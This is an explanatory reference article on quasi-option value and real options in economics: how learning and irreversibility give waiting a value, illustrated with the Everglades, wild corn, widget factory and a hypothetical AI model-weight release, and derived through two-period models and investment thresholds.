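# Quasi-option value and the economics of delaying irreversible decisions under uncertainty

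## Irreversible decisions, uncertainty and the ordinary cost-benefit rule

Quasi-option value, a concept from environmental economics, is the gain a decision-maker can expect from learning more before the next decision if she does not act now. It matters for irreversible decisions, meaning actions that are impossible or too costly to undo, such as flooding a valley or building a plant that can make only one product. Economists studying wilderness land developed the idea in the 1970s, and others studying business investment later developed a closely related theory called real options.

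McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, open with a government that is planning a canal through Everglades National Park in Florida. The benefits are those of the canal. The costs are the construction work and the loss of the park as a place for recreation. An analyst who follows the ordinary method discounts all of these to the present, subtracts the costs from the benefits, and recommends the canal if anything is left over. (Discounting means counting later sums for less than present ones: at 4 percent a year, 100 due in a year is worth about 96 today.)

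The ordinary cost-benefit rule, known as the net present value rule, is to act whenever net present value is positive. Net present value is the expected benefits minus the expected costs of acting now compared with never acting, discounted to today. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, describes the rule as the most common way of evaluating investments and effects on ecosystems.

The rule compares building the canal now with never building it, so it leaves out the option of building later. This omission matters because if the government builds and then discovers that the wetland was worth far more than it had assumed, the damage is permanent. If it waits and discovers that the canal was a good idea, it can still build, and has lost only the benefits of the years in between. McDonald and Siegel conclude that the government should build only if benefits exceed costs by some margin, and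 in their simulations waiting can be the better choice until benefits are twice the cost.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, is harsher, calling net present value "an unreliable criterion" for irreversible commitments. A negative value still means the investor should hold off, but a positive one is little help in deciding unless this is the last chance to invest. Bernanke notes that it is easy to construct cases in which a project with a small positive value should go ahead at once while one with an enormous value should wait. The right choice depends on how much the investor can expect to learn soon and how much the delay would cost.

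### Irreversibility, uncertainty and learning

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. He distinguishes an economic conception of irreversibility, which concerns the value of staying flexible, from an ethical one, which concerns what is distinctive about certain environmental harms. The models in this literature use the economic conception.

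In that sense irreversibility comes in degrees. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its book on environmental cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a primary forest that farmers clear. A secondary forest may eventually grow in its place and look much the same, though its ecology will differ. Machinery also varies in how easily it can be converted to another use. A machine tool is of little use as anything else, but the owner of an oil-fired power plant may be able to convert it to coal. Graham-Tomasi's *Quasi-Option Value* (1993) defines these degrees more exactly. One position is more flexible than another if, for any given switching cost, the decision-maker can reach more new positions from it. In the extreme case, nothing she does from her current position will alter what happens next.

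Spending money can be as irreversible as clearing a forest. A fishing fleet is the usual example in the natural resources literature, because the boats have few other uses and the owners cannot recover what they spent if the catch fails. Economists call such spending a sunk cost.

Bernanke observes that most theories of investment allowed for what the investor already knows and what he will learn only after investing. He adds what the investor does not know yet but can learn by waiting. Only this last kind of information affects when to invest. A mining company that can learn the size of a deposit only by digging has no reason to wait for that information.

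In the formal models, learning means receiving a signal that is statistically related to the truth and revising one's probabilities accordingly. A survey of a wilderness area's value to visitors is one such signal, and a larger sample makes it more informative. The value of information is the best expected result the decision-maker can achieve with the signal, minus the best she can achieve without it. Graham-Tomasi shows that better information never has a negative value to a single decision-maker of this kind, but its value can easily be zero. For example, even a well-conducted study of the Everglades has no value for the government's choice if it could not change that choice.

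### Why the conditions have to hold together

Delaying a decision to learn more has value only when the act is irreversible, its results are uncertain, and new information may arrive before the next chance to decide.

If the government could restore the Everglades completely and recover the money it had spent, it might as well build at once, collect the benefits while it watched what happened, and reverse course if the results were bad. McDonald and Siegel likewise argue that waiting would have no value for a firm that could always be sure of recovering its investment. If everyone knew the value of the canal and of the park for all time to come, there would be nothing to find out by waiting. And if the value of the park were uncertain but no research or experience could make it clearer, the government would face the same gamble next year as today. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains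 nothing when nobody can resolve the ignorance.

The chapter also notes that some economists attribute most of the value of delay to uncertainty and the chance to learn, and think irreversibility matters less than the literature suggests.

A project may also be worth postponing for reasons unrelated to learning. Construction costs may be falling, or traffic on the canal may be sure to grow, so that building in five years is better than building now. Traeger uses the term "simple option value" for the value of still being able to act later even without learning anything new. An analyst who attributes the whole benefit of a delay to information will overstate what the information is worth.

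Waiting also causes losses. Bernanke counts the output that the investor forgoes and the higher cost of building later, and a government that postpones a useful canal deprives people of it during the delay. Delay may have value when the conditions hold, but whether that value exceeds the losses depends on the size of each.

### Two literatures

The environmental work came first. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked how uncertainty about environmental costs should affect decisions about development. They concluded that in certain important cases this uncertainty is a reason for some restriction on development. They coined the term quasi-option value for the extra value preservation has when a planner recognizes that she may learn its true benefits.

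In the same year, Henry's (1974) *Investment decisions under uncertainty* independently examined a ring road around Paris whose construction would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values choose irreversible options more often than they should, even if they are indifferent to risk. He called this the irreversibility effect, a term that now refers to the result that expecting more information makes it optimal to commit less today.

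In the 1980s, Michael Hanemann restated the idea in terms of decision theory. He treated quasi-option value as a conditional value of information, meaning the value of learning more given that the land has not yet been developed. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that this differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. If developing at once is the right choice even for someone who expects news, the news is worth nothing to the overall decision because she will not wait for it, although it would have been worth something had she waited.

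Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, estimate the value of delay in a partly hypothetical case. Botanists had found a perennial wild relative of corn in a remote mountain range in Mexico, and breeders hoped to use it to develop a cheaper crop. The calculation assumes a 25 percent chance that preserving the tract where it grows brings any such benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and a 90 percent chance that developing the tract brings future benefits, up to $7 billion. The expected benefit of future development is $3.111 billion, about four times the $0.763 billion expected from future preservation. Keeping the choice open is nevertheless worth $0.328 billion. A planner who expects to learn more about these future benefits should develop now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

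The investment literature started from a different problem, explaining why business investment swings so sharply. Bernanke's 1983 paper on this problem includes the example of an economy that imports energy and faces a new exporters' cartel. Nobody knows how long the cartel will last. Investors can build machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it, but cannot convert one kind into the other. Both kinds earn a positive return, and idle funds earn nothing. Even so, risk-neutral investors may do best to wait for a time to see whether the cartel survives.

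McDonald and Siegel (1986) treated the right to invest as a financial option and derived a formula for its value and for when to exercise it. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) described an emerging body of work on spending that firms cannot recover but can postpone. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* brought real options to a wide readership.

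Economists have disagreed about whether the two literatures found the same quantity. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that they did. Traeger, following work by Mensink and Requate in 2005, shows that they did not. The Dixit-Pindyck option value is the gain from choosing between now and later, with learning, rather than between now and never. Fisher's proof uses a different benchmark, in which someone who ignores learning may still develop the land later, so the simple option value drops out of the comparison. Keeping Traeger's distinction is safer because the two quantities can differ in size and enter the decision in different ways.

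There is little evidence on how large these values are for environmental decisions. The OECD chapter reports a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. A survey about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, suggested a larger effect. The compensation people wanted for giving up a year of learning was more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement, though the sample was only 158. The OECD chapter also warns against adding quasi-option value to a project's accounts as another environmental benefit. It is a gain from making decisions in a better order, and a planner who already compares all her strategies, including waiting, doesn't need to calculate it separately.

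### The older option value

The name includes "quasi" because welfare economists were already using "option value" to mean the extra value people place on keeping a good available when they are unsure whether they will want it. Burton Weisbrod introduced that concept in 1964.

Suppose a woman has an even chance of visiting a certain park next year, and a visit would be worth 40 to her beyond what it costs. Her expected benefit is 20, but she might pay up to 23 today for a guarantee that the park will be open. Her option price is then 23, and the 3 above her expected benefit is option value in Weisbrod's sense. It comes from her attitude to risk, and would be zero if she cared only about the expected benefit.

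Later work showed that this difference can also be negative, depending on people's preferences. Fisher contrasts this older, static concept, which is tied to risk aversion, with quasi-option value, which arises over time, does not need risk aversion, and is never negative. The woman in the example learns nothing before she pays. A planner with a quasi-option value may be indifferent to risk and still wait because she expects to learn more.

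### A release that nobody can recall

The question arises for artificial intelligence when developers choose how to make their models available. A model consists largely of numerical parameters, called weights, which the developer sets by training. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can copy and run the model. It cannot recall those copies, whatever it later discovers about the model's abilities. With hosted access, users reach the model on the developer's servers, and the developer can withdraw that access. Withdrawal stops further use through those servers but does not repair harm that users have already done, so hosted access is only partly reversible.

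A simple example, with invented figures, runs through the rest of this reference. A developer has finished a model and could publish its weights today. If the model is safe, the release is worth 100. If it is dangerous, the release costs 1,000. The chance that it is dangerous is 5 percent. The units are arbitrary, the sums include gains and losses to everyone rather than to the developer alone, and the decision-maker is indifferent to risk. The expected value of releasing now is

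0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 95 − 50 = 45.

Never releasing the model is worth zero, so a developer following the net present value rule releases it. Release would fail the rule only if the chance of danger exceeded one in eleven, or about 9 percent. The expected value of 45 is a probability-weighted average of two possible outcomes, a gain of 100 and a loss of 1,000, and the developer does not know which will occur. The calculation also leaves out the option of testing the model for another year before deciding.

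## How expected learning gives waiting a value

The developer can release its model now, never release it, or test it for a year and then decide. To compare the third choice with the other two, it has to put a value on waiting, which depends on what it will know and what it will still be free to do when the year is over. Traeger works this out in a two-period model, reproducing the results of Arrow and Fisher and of Henry and showing how their option value differs from the one that investment theorists use.

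### Two periods and three values of holding back

In the first period the decision-maker either acts (x₁ = 1) or holds back (x₁ = 0). If she holds back, she chooses again in the second period (x₂ = 1 or x₂ = 0). Acting is irreversible, so if x₁ = 1, then x₂ must also be 1.

Her payoff is u₁(x₁) in the first period plus u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) in the second, where u₂ is already discounted to the present. The symbol θ stands for whatever she is unsure about, such as the value of a forest or the danger of a model. At the start she has only probabilities for θ, and E[ ] is the probability-weighted average over its possible values.

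The value of acting at once is

V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)].

Learning makes no difference to this figure, because she can no longer respond to the news.

The value of holding back depends on her situation. Suppose first that she will learn θ between the two periods. She will then choose the better action for whatever θ turns out to be, so holding back is worth

Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max{u₂(0, 0, θ), u₂(0, 1, θ)}],

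where l stands for learning. If she can postpone the decision but will learn nothing in the meantime, she has to choose the action that is better on average:

Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max{E[u₂(0, 0, θ)], E[u₂(0, 1, θ)]}.

Here p stands for postponement. And if the choice is now or never, holding back today means holding back for good:

Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)].

The formulas for Vˡ(0) and Vᵖ(0) contain the same terms in a different order. With learning, the decision-maker finds the best action for each possible θ and then averages the results, whereas without learning she averages first and then picks one action for every case. The average of the best results can never be lower than the best of the average results, so Vˡ(0) is at least as large as Vᵖ(0). This follows from Jensen's inequality, but also from the fact that a person who receives news can ignore it and do what she would have done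 anyway, so expecting news cannot make her worse off.

Similarly, Vᵖ(0) is at least as large as Vⁿ(0), because someone who can act later is also free not to.

### Why averages favour irreversible acts

Henry's result about planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages follows from this difference in order. Such a planner calculates Vᵖ(0) instead of Vˡ(0), so she undervalues waiting. She values immediate action correctly, because V(1) is an average whether or not she expects news. As a result, she will sometimes act at once when she should have waited, but she will never make the opposite mistake. This is true even if she is not risk-averse.

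In the release example, after a conclusive test the developer will know whether release would bring a gain of 100 or a loss of 1,000, and it will publish only if release would bring the gain. An analyst who works with the average overlooks this and treats the release as a sure gain of 45, which there is no reason to postpone if it shrinks with delay.

The error can be large. In Fisher and Hanemann's wild corn example, a planner who works with averages develops the tract for any immediate advantage, instead of requiring one of $0.328 billion. Fisher remarks that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have used averages this way. The method is correct if nobody will learn anything before the second decision, because Vᵖ(0) is then the right figure.

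Arrow and Fisher proposed correcting the ordinary calculation. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, describe this correction as a shadow tax on development, a notional charge that the planner subtracts from the value of developing immediately. If the charge equals Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0), a planner who otherwise ignores learning will make the same decision as one who fully accounts for it.

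These results concern an all-or-nothing choice, but a planner can often develop part of a tract. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, Graham-Tomasi (1985) lets the planner develop any amount and assumes that each additional acre, whether developed or preserved, adds less benefit than the one before. He proves that a planner who expects to learn the truth never develops more in the first period than one who does not expect to learn it. She develops strictly less if some possible finding would make her wish she had developed less.

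When the planner can choose how much land to develop, the shadow tax no longer equals the value of learning, because the tax applies to the last hectare she develops and the value of learning is measured over her whole plan. Graham-Tomasi proposes calling the tax a "quasi-option tax" to distinguish it from the value of learning.

*Option Value and Flexibility* points out that Arrow, Fisher and Henry also assume that the benefits of the two periods simply add up, a limitation Epstein emphasised in 1980. Traeger's all-or-nothing comparison does not need this assumption.

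### Three option values and a decision rule

Traeger defines the option values as differences between the values of holding back. Quasi-option value is what learning adds:

QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0).

Simple option value is what the chance to postpone adds by itself:

SOV = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0).

Neither can be negative. Net present value becomes

NPV = V(1) − Vⁿ(0).

The decision rule follows in one step. Acting now is better than waiting if V(1) is larger than Vˡ(0). Subtracting Vⁿ(0) from both sides turns the left side into net present value and the right side into the sum of the two option values. The decision-maker should therefore act now only if

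NPV > QOV + SOV.

Simple option value belongs in the rule because someone who waits today can still carry out the project next period. She therefore gives up only the value the project loses through the delay, not its whole net present value.

The Dixit-Pindyck option value sets the choice between now and later, with learning, against the choice between now and never:

DPOV = max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vⁿ(0)}.

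This value already accounts for what she could gain by acting at once. If it is positive, she should wait. If it is zero, waiting gains her nothing, and she can follow the ordinary rule of acting if net present value is positive and dropping the project if it is negative.

### The release example with a year of testing

Suppose that a year of testing will show with certainty whether the model is dangerous, that the testing itself costs nothing, and that nobody else releases a similar model in the meantime. The discount factor is 0.9, so a gain or loss counts for 90 percent as much if it comes a year later. This is a heavy discount for one year, and it represents everything that people lose by getting the model late.

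Releasing now is worth 45, as before, and never releasing is worth zero. If the developer waits a year and learns nothing, it will release the model on the same odds as today, which is worth

0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

If it waits and learns the truth, it will publish a safe model and withhold a dangerous one:

0.9 × (0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0) = 85.5.

Quasi-option value is 85.5 − 40.5 = 45. This is the discounted expected loss that testing lets the developer avoid, 0.9 × 0.05 × 1,000. Simple option value is 40.5 − 0 = 40.5. Their sum, 85.5, exceeds the net present value of releasing now, 45, so the developer should wait. The Dixit-Pindyck option value, which is the value of waiting minus the value of releasing now, is 85.5 − 45 = 40.5.

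It is a coincidence that quasi-option value equals net present value here, and that simple option value equals the Dixit-Pindyck option value. With a discount factor of 0.8, quasi-option value would be 40, simple option value 36 and the Dixit-Pindyck option value 31.

The gain of 40.5 is the difference between two effects of waiting. Waiting avoids an expected loss of 50, but it reduces the expected benefit of a safe release by 9.5, from 95 to 85.5. Waiting is better as long as the discount factor is above 45/95, or about 0.47. The developer could accept such heavy discounting only because the test is perfect and the possible loss is ten times the possible gain.

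The table shows how the results change with the chance of danger when the discount factor stays at 0.9 and the test is perfect. Because never releasing is worth zero, the column for waiting without learning also shows the simple option value.

| Chance of danger | Release now (net present value) | Wait without learning | Wait with full learning | Quasi-option value | Dixit-Pindyck option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
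| 0.5% | 94.5 | 85.05 | 89.55 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 5% | 45 | 40.5 | 85.5 | 45 | 40.5 |
| 10% | −10 | 0 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| 50% | −450 | 0 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

At a 0.5 percent chance of danger, the developer should release at once even though quasi-option value is positive. Delay without learning would lower its expected payoff by 9.45, and learning would add back only 4.5. Waiting becomes the better choice when the chance of danger reaches about 1 percent.

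At 10 percent, the ordinary rule rejects the release, but waiting is worth 81. Testing is valuable here because the model is likely to turn out to be safe, in which case the developer can release it. A developer who dropped the project for good because of its negative net present value would lose that chance. As in the Everglades case, the ordinary rule omits the value of waiting, but here the omission leads to too little action.

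Quasi-option value falls again when danger becomes very likely. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) explains this pattern by translating the problem into financial options. In a yes-or-no choice of this kind, quasi-option value is the smaller of two discounted sums, the expected gain from the cases where acting is right and the expected loss from the cases where acting is wrong. It peaks when the two are equal, which in the release example happens when the chance of danger is one in eleven. Information is worth most to the developer at that point because its present knowledge favors neither publishing nor not publishing.

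### News that cannot change the choice

The calculation so far assumes a perfect test. Suppose instead that the year of testing can only revise the chance of danger from 5 percent to either 2 or 8 percent, with equal probability. A release would be worth 78 at 2 percent and 12 at 8 percent, so the developer would release in both cases. The average of 78 and 12 is 45, which is what the release was worth before the test, so quasi-option value is zero. Waiting is worth only 40.5, and the developer should release now.

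The developer would know more about its model at the end of the year, but that knowledge could not change its decision, just as the Everglades study could not change the government's, so it would have no value for the decision.

News can also change the choice and still be worth little. Suppose the test would revise the chance of danger to either zero or 10 percent, again with equal probability. The developer would publish after the good result and withhold the model after the bad one, so waiting would be worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0) = 45. The quasi-option value is 4.5, which equals the cost of the delay, so the developer is indifferent between waiting and publishing now. The value is small because withholding the model after the bad result avoids an expected loss of only 10.

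By the same reasoning, however good the tests are, quasi-option value is zero for a developer that has already committed to publishing regardless of what they find. The formula for Vˡ(0) assumes that the decision-maker will choose the better action once she has the news, and this developer has given up that choice.

### Whether quasi-option value can be negative

In *The quasi-option value of irreversible development* (1984), the economist A. Myrick Freeman disputed the claim that quasi-option value is always positive. He used a model much like Arrow and Fisher's, in which information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. In their 1985 reply, Fisher and Hanemann argued that he had calculated a different quantity.

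In Freeman's model, development brings a known benefit B in the first period. In the second period, developed land brings a gain G with probability p and a loss L with probability 1 − p. Developing at once is therefore worth B + pG − (1 − p)L. A planner who waits and learns the truth will develop only if the outcome is a gain, so waiting is worth pG. The advantage of waiting over developing is

(1 − p)L − B.

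This difference is negative if the immediate benefit is large enough. Freeman mistook it for quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann call it the net benefit of preservation.

Quasi-option value is the difference between the value of waiting with learning and the value of waiting without it. If the second-period payoff is positive on average, a planner who waits without learning will develop in the second period and expect pG − (1 − p)L. Subtracting this from pG, her expected payoff with learning, leaves (1 − p)L, the expected loss that information allows her to avoid. This difference cannot be negative and does not depend on the immediate benefit B.

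Suppose B is 25, G is 60, L is 40 and the two outcomes are equally likely. Developing now is worth 25 + 30 − 20 = 35. Waiting is worth 30 with learning and 10 without it, so quasi-option value, the value of information if the planner waits, is 30 − 10 = 20. The net benefit of preservation is 30 − 35 = −5, so the planner should develop now even though quasi-option value is positive.

Fisher and Hanemann accept that immediate development can be the right choice in such a case, and add that Arrow and Fisher had never denied it. According to the 1974 article, irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, and the planner should then weigh the remaining benefits against the costs as usual. A positive quasi-option value is therefore weak evidence for delay. Almost any decision has one if useful news may arrive, including many that nobody should postpone.

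Fisher and Hanemann concede to Freeman that Arrow and Fisher's conclusions do not apply when only development produces the information.

Some of the confusion persists. The OECD chapter prefers to define quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative, developing now or preserving forever. In the release example with a 0.5 percent chance of danger, this definition gives 89.55 − 94.5 = −4.95, whereas Traeger's gives 4.5. Anyone comparing published estimates has to check which definition each one uses.

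### Whether the two option values are the same

Fisher's claim that quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck option value are equivalent was meant to let environmental economists borrow results from the much larger literature on investment. His proof depends on changing the benchmark, which makes the other terms in the two formulas cancel.

Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in this proof. They split the Dixit-Pindyck option value into quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value", which is the gain or loss from acting later when no new information arrives. The postponement value is Vᵖ(0) − V(1) in Traeger's notation, and it is usually a loss.

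Dixit and Pindyck's own example of a widget factory shows the difference. The factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for 200 this year. From next year the price will be either 300 or 100 for good, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10 percent. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* works through the figures, which are rounded here:

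- Building now is worth 600.
- Committing now to build next year, whatever the price, is worth 545.
- Waiting to see the price, and building only if it rises, is worth 773.

Quasi-option value is the gap between 773 and 545, or about 227. The Dixit-Pindyck option value is the gap between 773 and 600, or 173. They differ by about 55, the amount the firm would lose by postponing the factory without learning anything. In the release example this loss is 4.5, the difference between a quasi-option value of 45 and a Dixit-Pindyck option value of 40.5.

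The two option values can be equal. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, show that Fisher's equivalence fails when someone who ignores learning would invest at once. The value of investing now then enters the Dixit-Pindyck comparison, so the terms don't cancel as his proof requires. They also point out that Mensink and Requate left out the opposite case, in which even someone who ignores learning would hold back. If holding back without learning is worth nothing to her, the two values are equal. This happens in the table at a 10 percent chance of danger, where both are 81.

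The Dixit-Pindyck option value can also be larger than quasi-option value when a project is expected to become more valuable with time, such as a mine whose ore is expected to rise in price. Part of the benefit of waiting then comes from this expected growth, which quasi-option value leaves out because it counts only the benefit of learning. Fisher accepted in 2005 that the two values are equal only in special cases.

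There is still some disagreement about whether an analyst should use quasi-option value or the Dixit-Pindyck option value. The 2015 finance paper favours the Dixit-Pindyck value, on the ground that quasi-option value alone is a poor guide precisely when the decision is difficult. If widgets sold for more this year, the case for building at once would be stronger. Quasi-option value would stay at 227, but the Dixit-Pindyck value would fall by the full amount of the increase until it reached zero.

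Traeger agrees that the Dixit-Pindyck option value is probably the more straightforward decision rule, but finds quasi-option value and simple option value more useful for explaining the trade-off. The separate figures do seem more informative for the release decision. The single figure of 40.5 shows that the developer should wait. The separate figures also show that a perfect test is worth 45 and that a year's delay costs 4.5 if the test reveals nothing. A developer that doubts its tests can then work out how much worse than perfect they could be before the delay stopped being worthwhile.

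Both calculations assume that the news arrives by a single later date. Many investors can instead act at any time and keep learning for as long as they wait. For them, the Dixit-Pindyck approach yields a threshold, which is a project value high enough to justify acting at once.

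## How large a return justifies acting now

To find this threshold, McDonald and Siegel consider a firm with the right to carry out one project. At any time, the firm can pay a fixed cost I, which it cannot recover, and receive a project worth V, the present value of the project's future net income. The right never expires, so the firm can wait as long as it likes.

### A project whose value keeps moving

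The value V drifts and fluctuates. Over a short interval dt it changes by

dV = αV dt + σV dz.

Here α is the expected growth rate, σ is the volatility and dz is a random shock that averages zero. Because both terms are proportional to V, V changes in percentage terms and never falls below zero. With a volatility of 20 percent a year, V has roughly a two-thirds chance of ending the year within about 20 percent of the value that growth alone would have produced.

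The firm always knows today's V and learns by watching it change. Unlike the developer in the two-period example, it never reaches a date when the uncertainty is over. After the firm has waited ten years, the next year is as hard to predict as the first was.

Waiting also has a cost, which Pindyck illustrates with an apartment building. The building's owner and someone who holds only the right to buy it both gain if its price rises, but only the owner collects rent. The lost rent, as a share of the building's value, is the payout forgone by waiting, written δ. It equals the total return investors require from the project minus the expected growth in its value.

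If δ were zero, the firm would lose nothing by waiting and would never invest, however profitable the project became. If δ were extremely high, the firm would in effect have to invest now or never, so the ordinary net present value rule would be correct.

### Value matching and smooth pasting

Let F(V) be the value of the right to invest. The right pays no income while the firm waits, so its only return is its own growth in value. For a risk-neutral firm this expected growth must equal the interest rate r. That requirement leads to a solution of the form F(V) = aVᵇ, where

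b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}.

Two conditions at the threshold V* then determine both a and V*.

The first condition is value matching. At the threshold, the right to invest must be worth exactly what the firm gets by using it, so F(V*) = V* − I.

The second condition is smooth pasting. At the threshold, a small rise in V must add as much to the value of the right as to the payoff from investing. Since the payoff V − I rises one for one with V, F′(V*) = 1. On a graph, the curve for waiting and the line for investing meet without a kink. If they met at a kink, the firm could do better by choosing a different threshold.

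Value matching gives aV*ᵇ = V* − I, and smooth pasting gives abV*ᵇ⁻¹ = 1. Multiplying the second equation by V* and substituting the first gives b(V* − I) = V*, and therefore

V* = I × b/(b − 1).

McDonald and Siegel reach the same formula in a way that shows the trade-off more directly. Suppose the firm decides to invest when V first reaches some level C. It will then gain C − I, but only at an unknown future date. They show that the promise of 1 at that date is worth (V/C)ᵇ today, so the whole plan is worth

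(C − I) × (V/C)ᵇ.

A higher C makes the eventual gain larger, but the firm has to wait longer for it and may never receive it. The best compromise is C = V*.

### What volatility does to the threshold

Suppose the interest rate and the payout are both 4 percent a year. The terms containing r − δ disappear and the formula becomes b = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2r/σ²). With a volatility of 20 percent, σ² is 0.04 and 2r/σ² is 2, so b = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. The threshold is 2/(2 − 1), or twice the cost. With a volatility of 40 percent, σ² is 0.16 and 2r/σ² is 0.5, so b is about 1.37 and the threshold is about 3.7 times the cost.

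| Volatility | b | Threshold as a multiple of cost | Value of the right when V = I, per 100 of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.37 | 1.42 | 12.9 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 25.0 |
| 30% | 1.57 | 2.76 | 35.9 |
| 40% | 1.37 | 3.73 | 45.2 |

The last column is for a project that would just break even today. The ordinary rule gives it a value of zero, but at a volatility of 20 percent the right to carry it out later is worth a quarter of the project's cost.

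For a project that costs 100, again with a volatility of 20 percent, investing when V is 150 brings a profit of 50, while the right to invest is worth 100 × (150/200)², or about 56. The firm should therefore wait. When V reaches 200, both figures are 100 and the firm should invest. But V has no expected growth in this example, so if it starts at 100, it has only an even chance of ever reaching 200.

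Higher volatility makes the opportunity to invest more valuable and immediate investment less attractive. The firm benefits from large rises in the project's value, V, but large falls do it no more harm than small ones, since it doesn't have to invest in either case. Pindyck uses this to explain why, when oil prices fell and became harder to predict in the mid-1980s, oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them.

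A higher payout lowers the threshold. At a volatility of 20 percent, raising δ from 4 to 8 percent lowers it from 2 to about 1.4 times the cost. A project that is losing value counts as having a high payout, because delay reduces what the firm gets from investing. Even when a firm expects V to fall by a quarter over the coming year, McDonald and Siegel find that it may do best to wait until V exceeds the cost by as much as 20 percent.

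Whether a higher interest rate raises or lowers the threshold depends on whether the payout changes with it. Pindyck holds the payout fixed, and raising the rate from 4 to 8 percent raises the threshold from 2 to about 2.8 times the cost, because postponing the expense saves more interest. McDonald and Siegel hold the project's expected growth fixed, so the payout rises with the interest rate and the threshold falls to about 1.6 times the cost.

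The same reasoning applies to how much capacity a firm builds. In *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm*, Pindyck (1986) gives an example with interest and payout at 5 percent. At a given level of demand, a firm that was certain about the future would install 1.5 units of capacity. With a volatility of 20 percent, it should install only 0.67. A firm that counted the benefit of being able to leave capacity idle in bad years but ignored the value of waiting would install about 2.3.

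The simple threshold also assumes that the right to invest lasts forever. If the right expires on a known date, the threshold falls by the last day to the project's cost, because the firm must then invest or lose the chance. No explicit formula gives the threshold before that day, so analysts calculate it numerically.

The other assumption is that the firm has only one project to consider. Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2003), in *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects*, study an investor who can build a small gas-fired power station or a larger and more expensive nuclear one. She should build the gas plant when the electricity price is moderately high and the nuclear plant when it is very high. Near the price at which the two are equally attractive, she should wait, even though she would build at once if only one were available. If the price then falls far enough, she builds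 the gas plant. With a single project and a single threshold, a falling price would never lead her to invest.

### The bad news principle

Bernanke noticed that possible good news does not affect the decision to wait, and he called this the bad news principle. Waiting lets an investor avoid an investment she would regret, but if the news is good she invests either way.

In an early version of the widget factory example, from Pindyck's 1990 paper, the factory costs 800, and a widget sells for 100 this year and for either 150 or 50 from next year on. As before, the odds are even and the interest rate is 10 percent. Building now is worth 300, but waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 386.

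The difference of 86 has two parts. By waiting, the firm gives up this year's sale of 100 but saves about 73 in present value by paying the 800 a year later, so the delay costs about 27. In return, if the price falls, the firm avoids building a factory that would lose 227 in present value. The expected saving is half of that, about 114, and subtracting the 27 leaves roughly 86.

The high price of 150 is not part of this calculation. If it were 200, building now would be worth 550 and waiting 636, still a difference of 86. The low price does matter. If it were above about 67 instead of 50, the firm should build at once. The probability of the low price also matters. Pindyck calculates that the firm should build immediately if the chance of a price rise is above 88 percent.

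Whether the principle holds depends on what the decision-maker loses by waiting. The widget firm loses one year's sales at today's price, and that loss is the same whether the price later goes to 150 or to 200. In the release example, the size of the possible gain matters because a year's delay takes a tenth off the whole benefit of a safe model. If a safe release were worth 200 instead of 100, the loss from waiting would rise from 9.5 to 19, and the advantage of waiting would shrink from 40.5 to 31.

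### Learning an unknown quantity

In McDonald and Siegel's model, the firm knows the rules that govern V's movements, and it waits to see how V moves. Often the investor is also unsure about a fixed quantity, such as a new market's growth rate.

Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2003), in *Investment timing under incomplete information*, assume that the firm observes the project's value but does not know its underlying growth rate. Each change in value therefore also gives the firm information about the project's future growth. The value at which the firm should invest depends on its current beliefs about growth. The firm always does better than it would if it knew that the growth rate equalled the average of the possible rates, because it can adapt as it learns.

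Greater volatility doesn't always make the option more valuable in their model. This is probably because, when the growth rate is unknown, volatility makes large gains more likely but also makes the growth rate harder to estimate. In a later erratum, Villeneuve, Mariotti and Décamps pointed out a mistake in the proof of one of their theorems.

A newer model makes the thresholds easier to calculate. In *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability*, Gierens and Neumann (2025) consider a firm that watches the profits available in a market before paying to enter. Profits grow at either a high or a low rate, and the firm starts with an estimate of the probability that the rate is high. They prove that the firm should enter once profits pass a threshold that depends on its current estimate. The threshold falls as the firm becomes more confident of high growth,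 and it always lies between the two thresholds that would apply if the growth rate were known.

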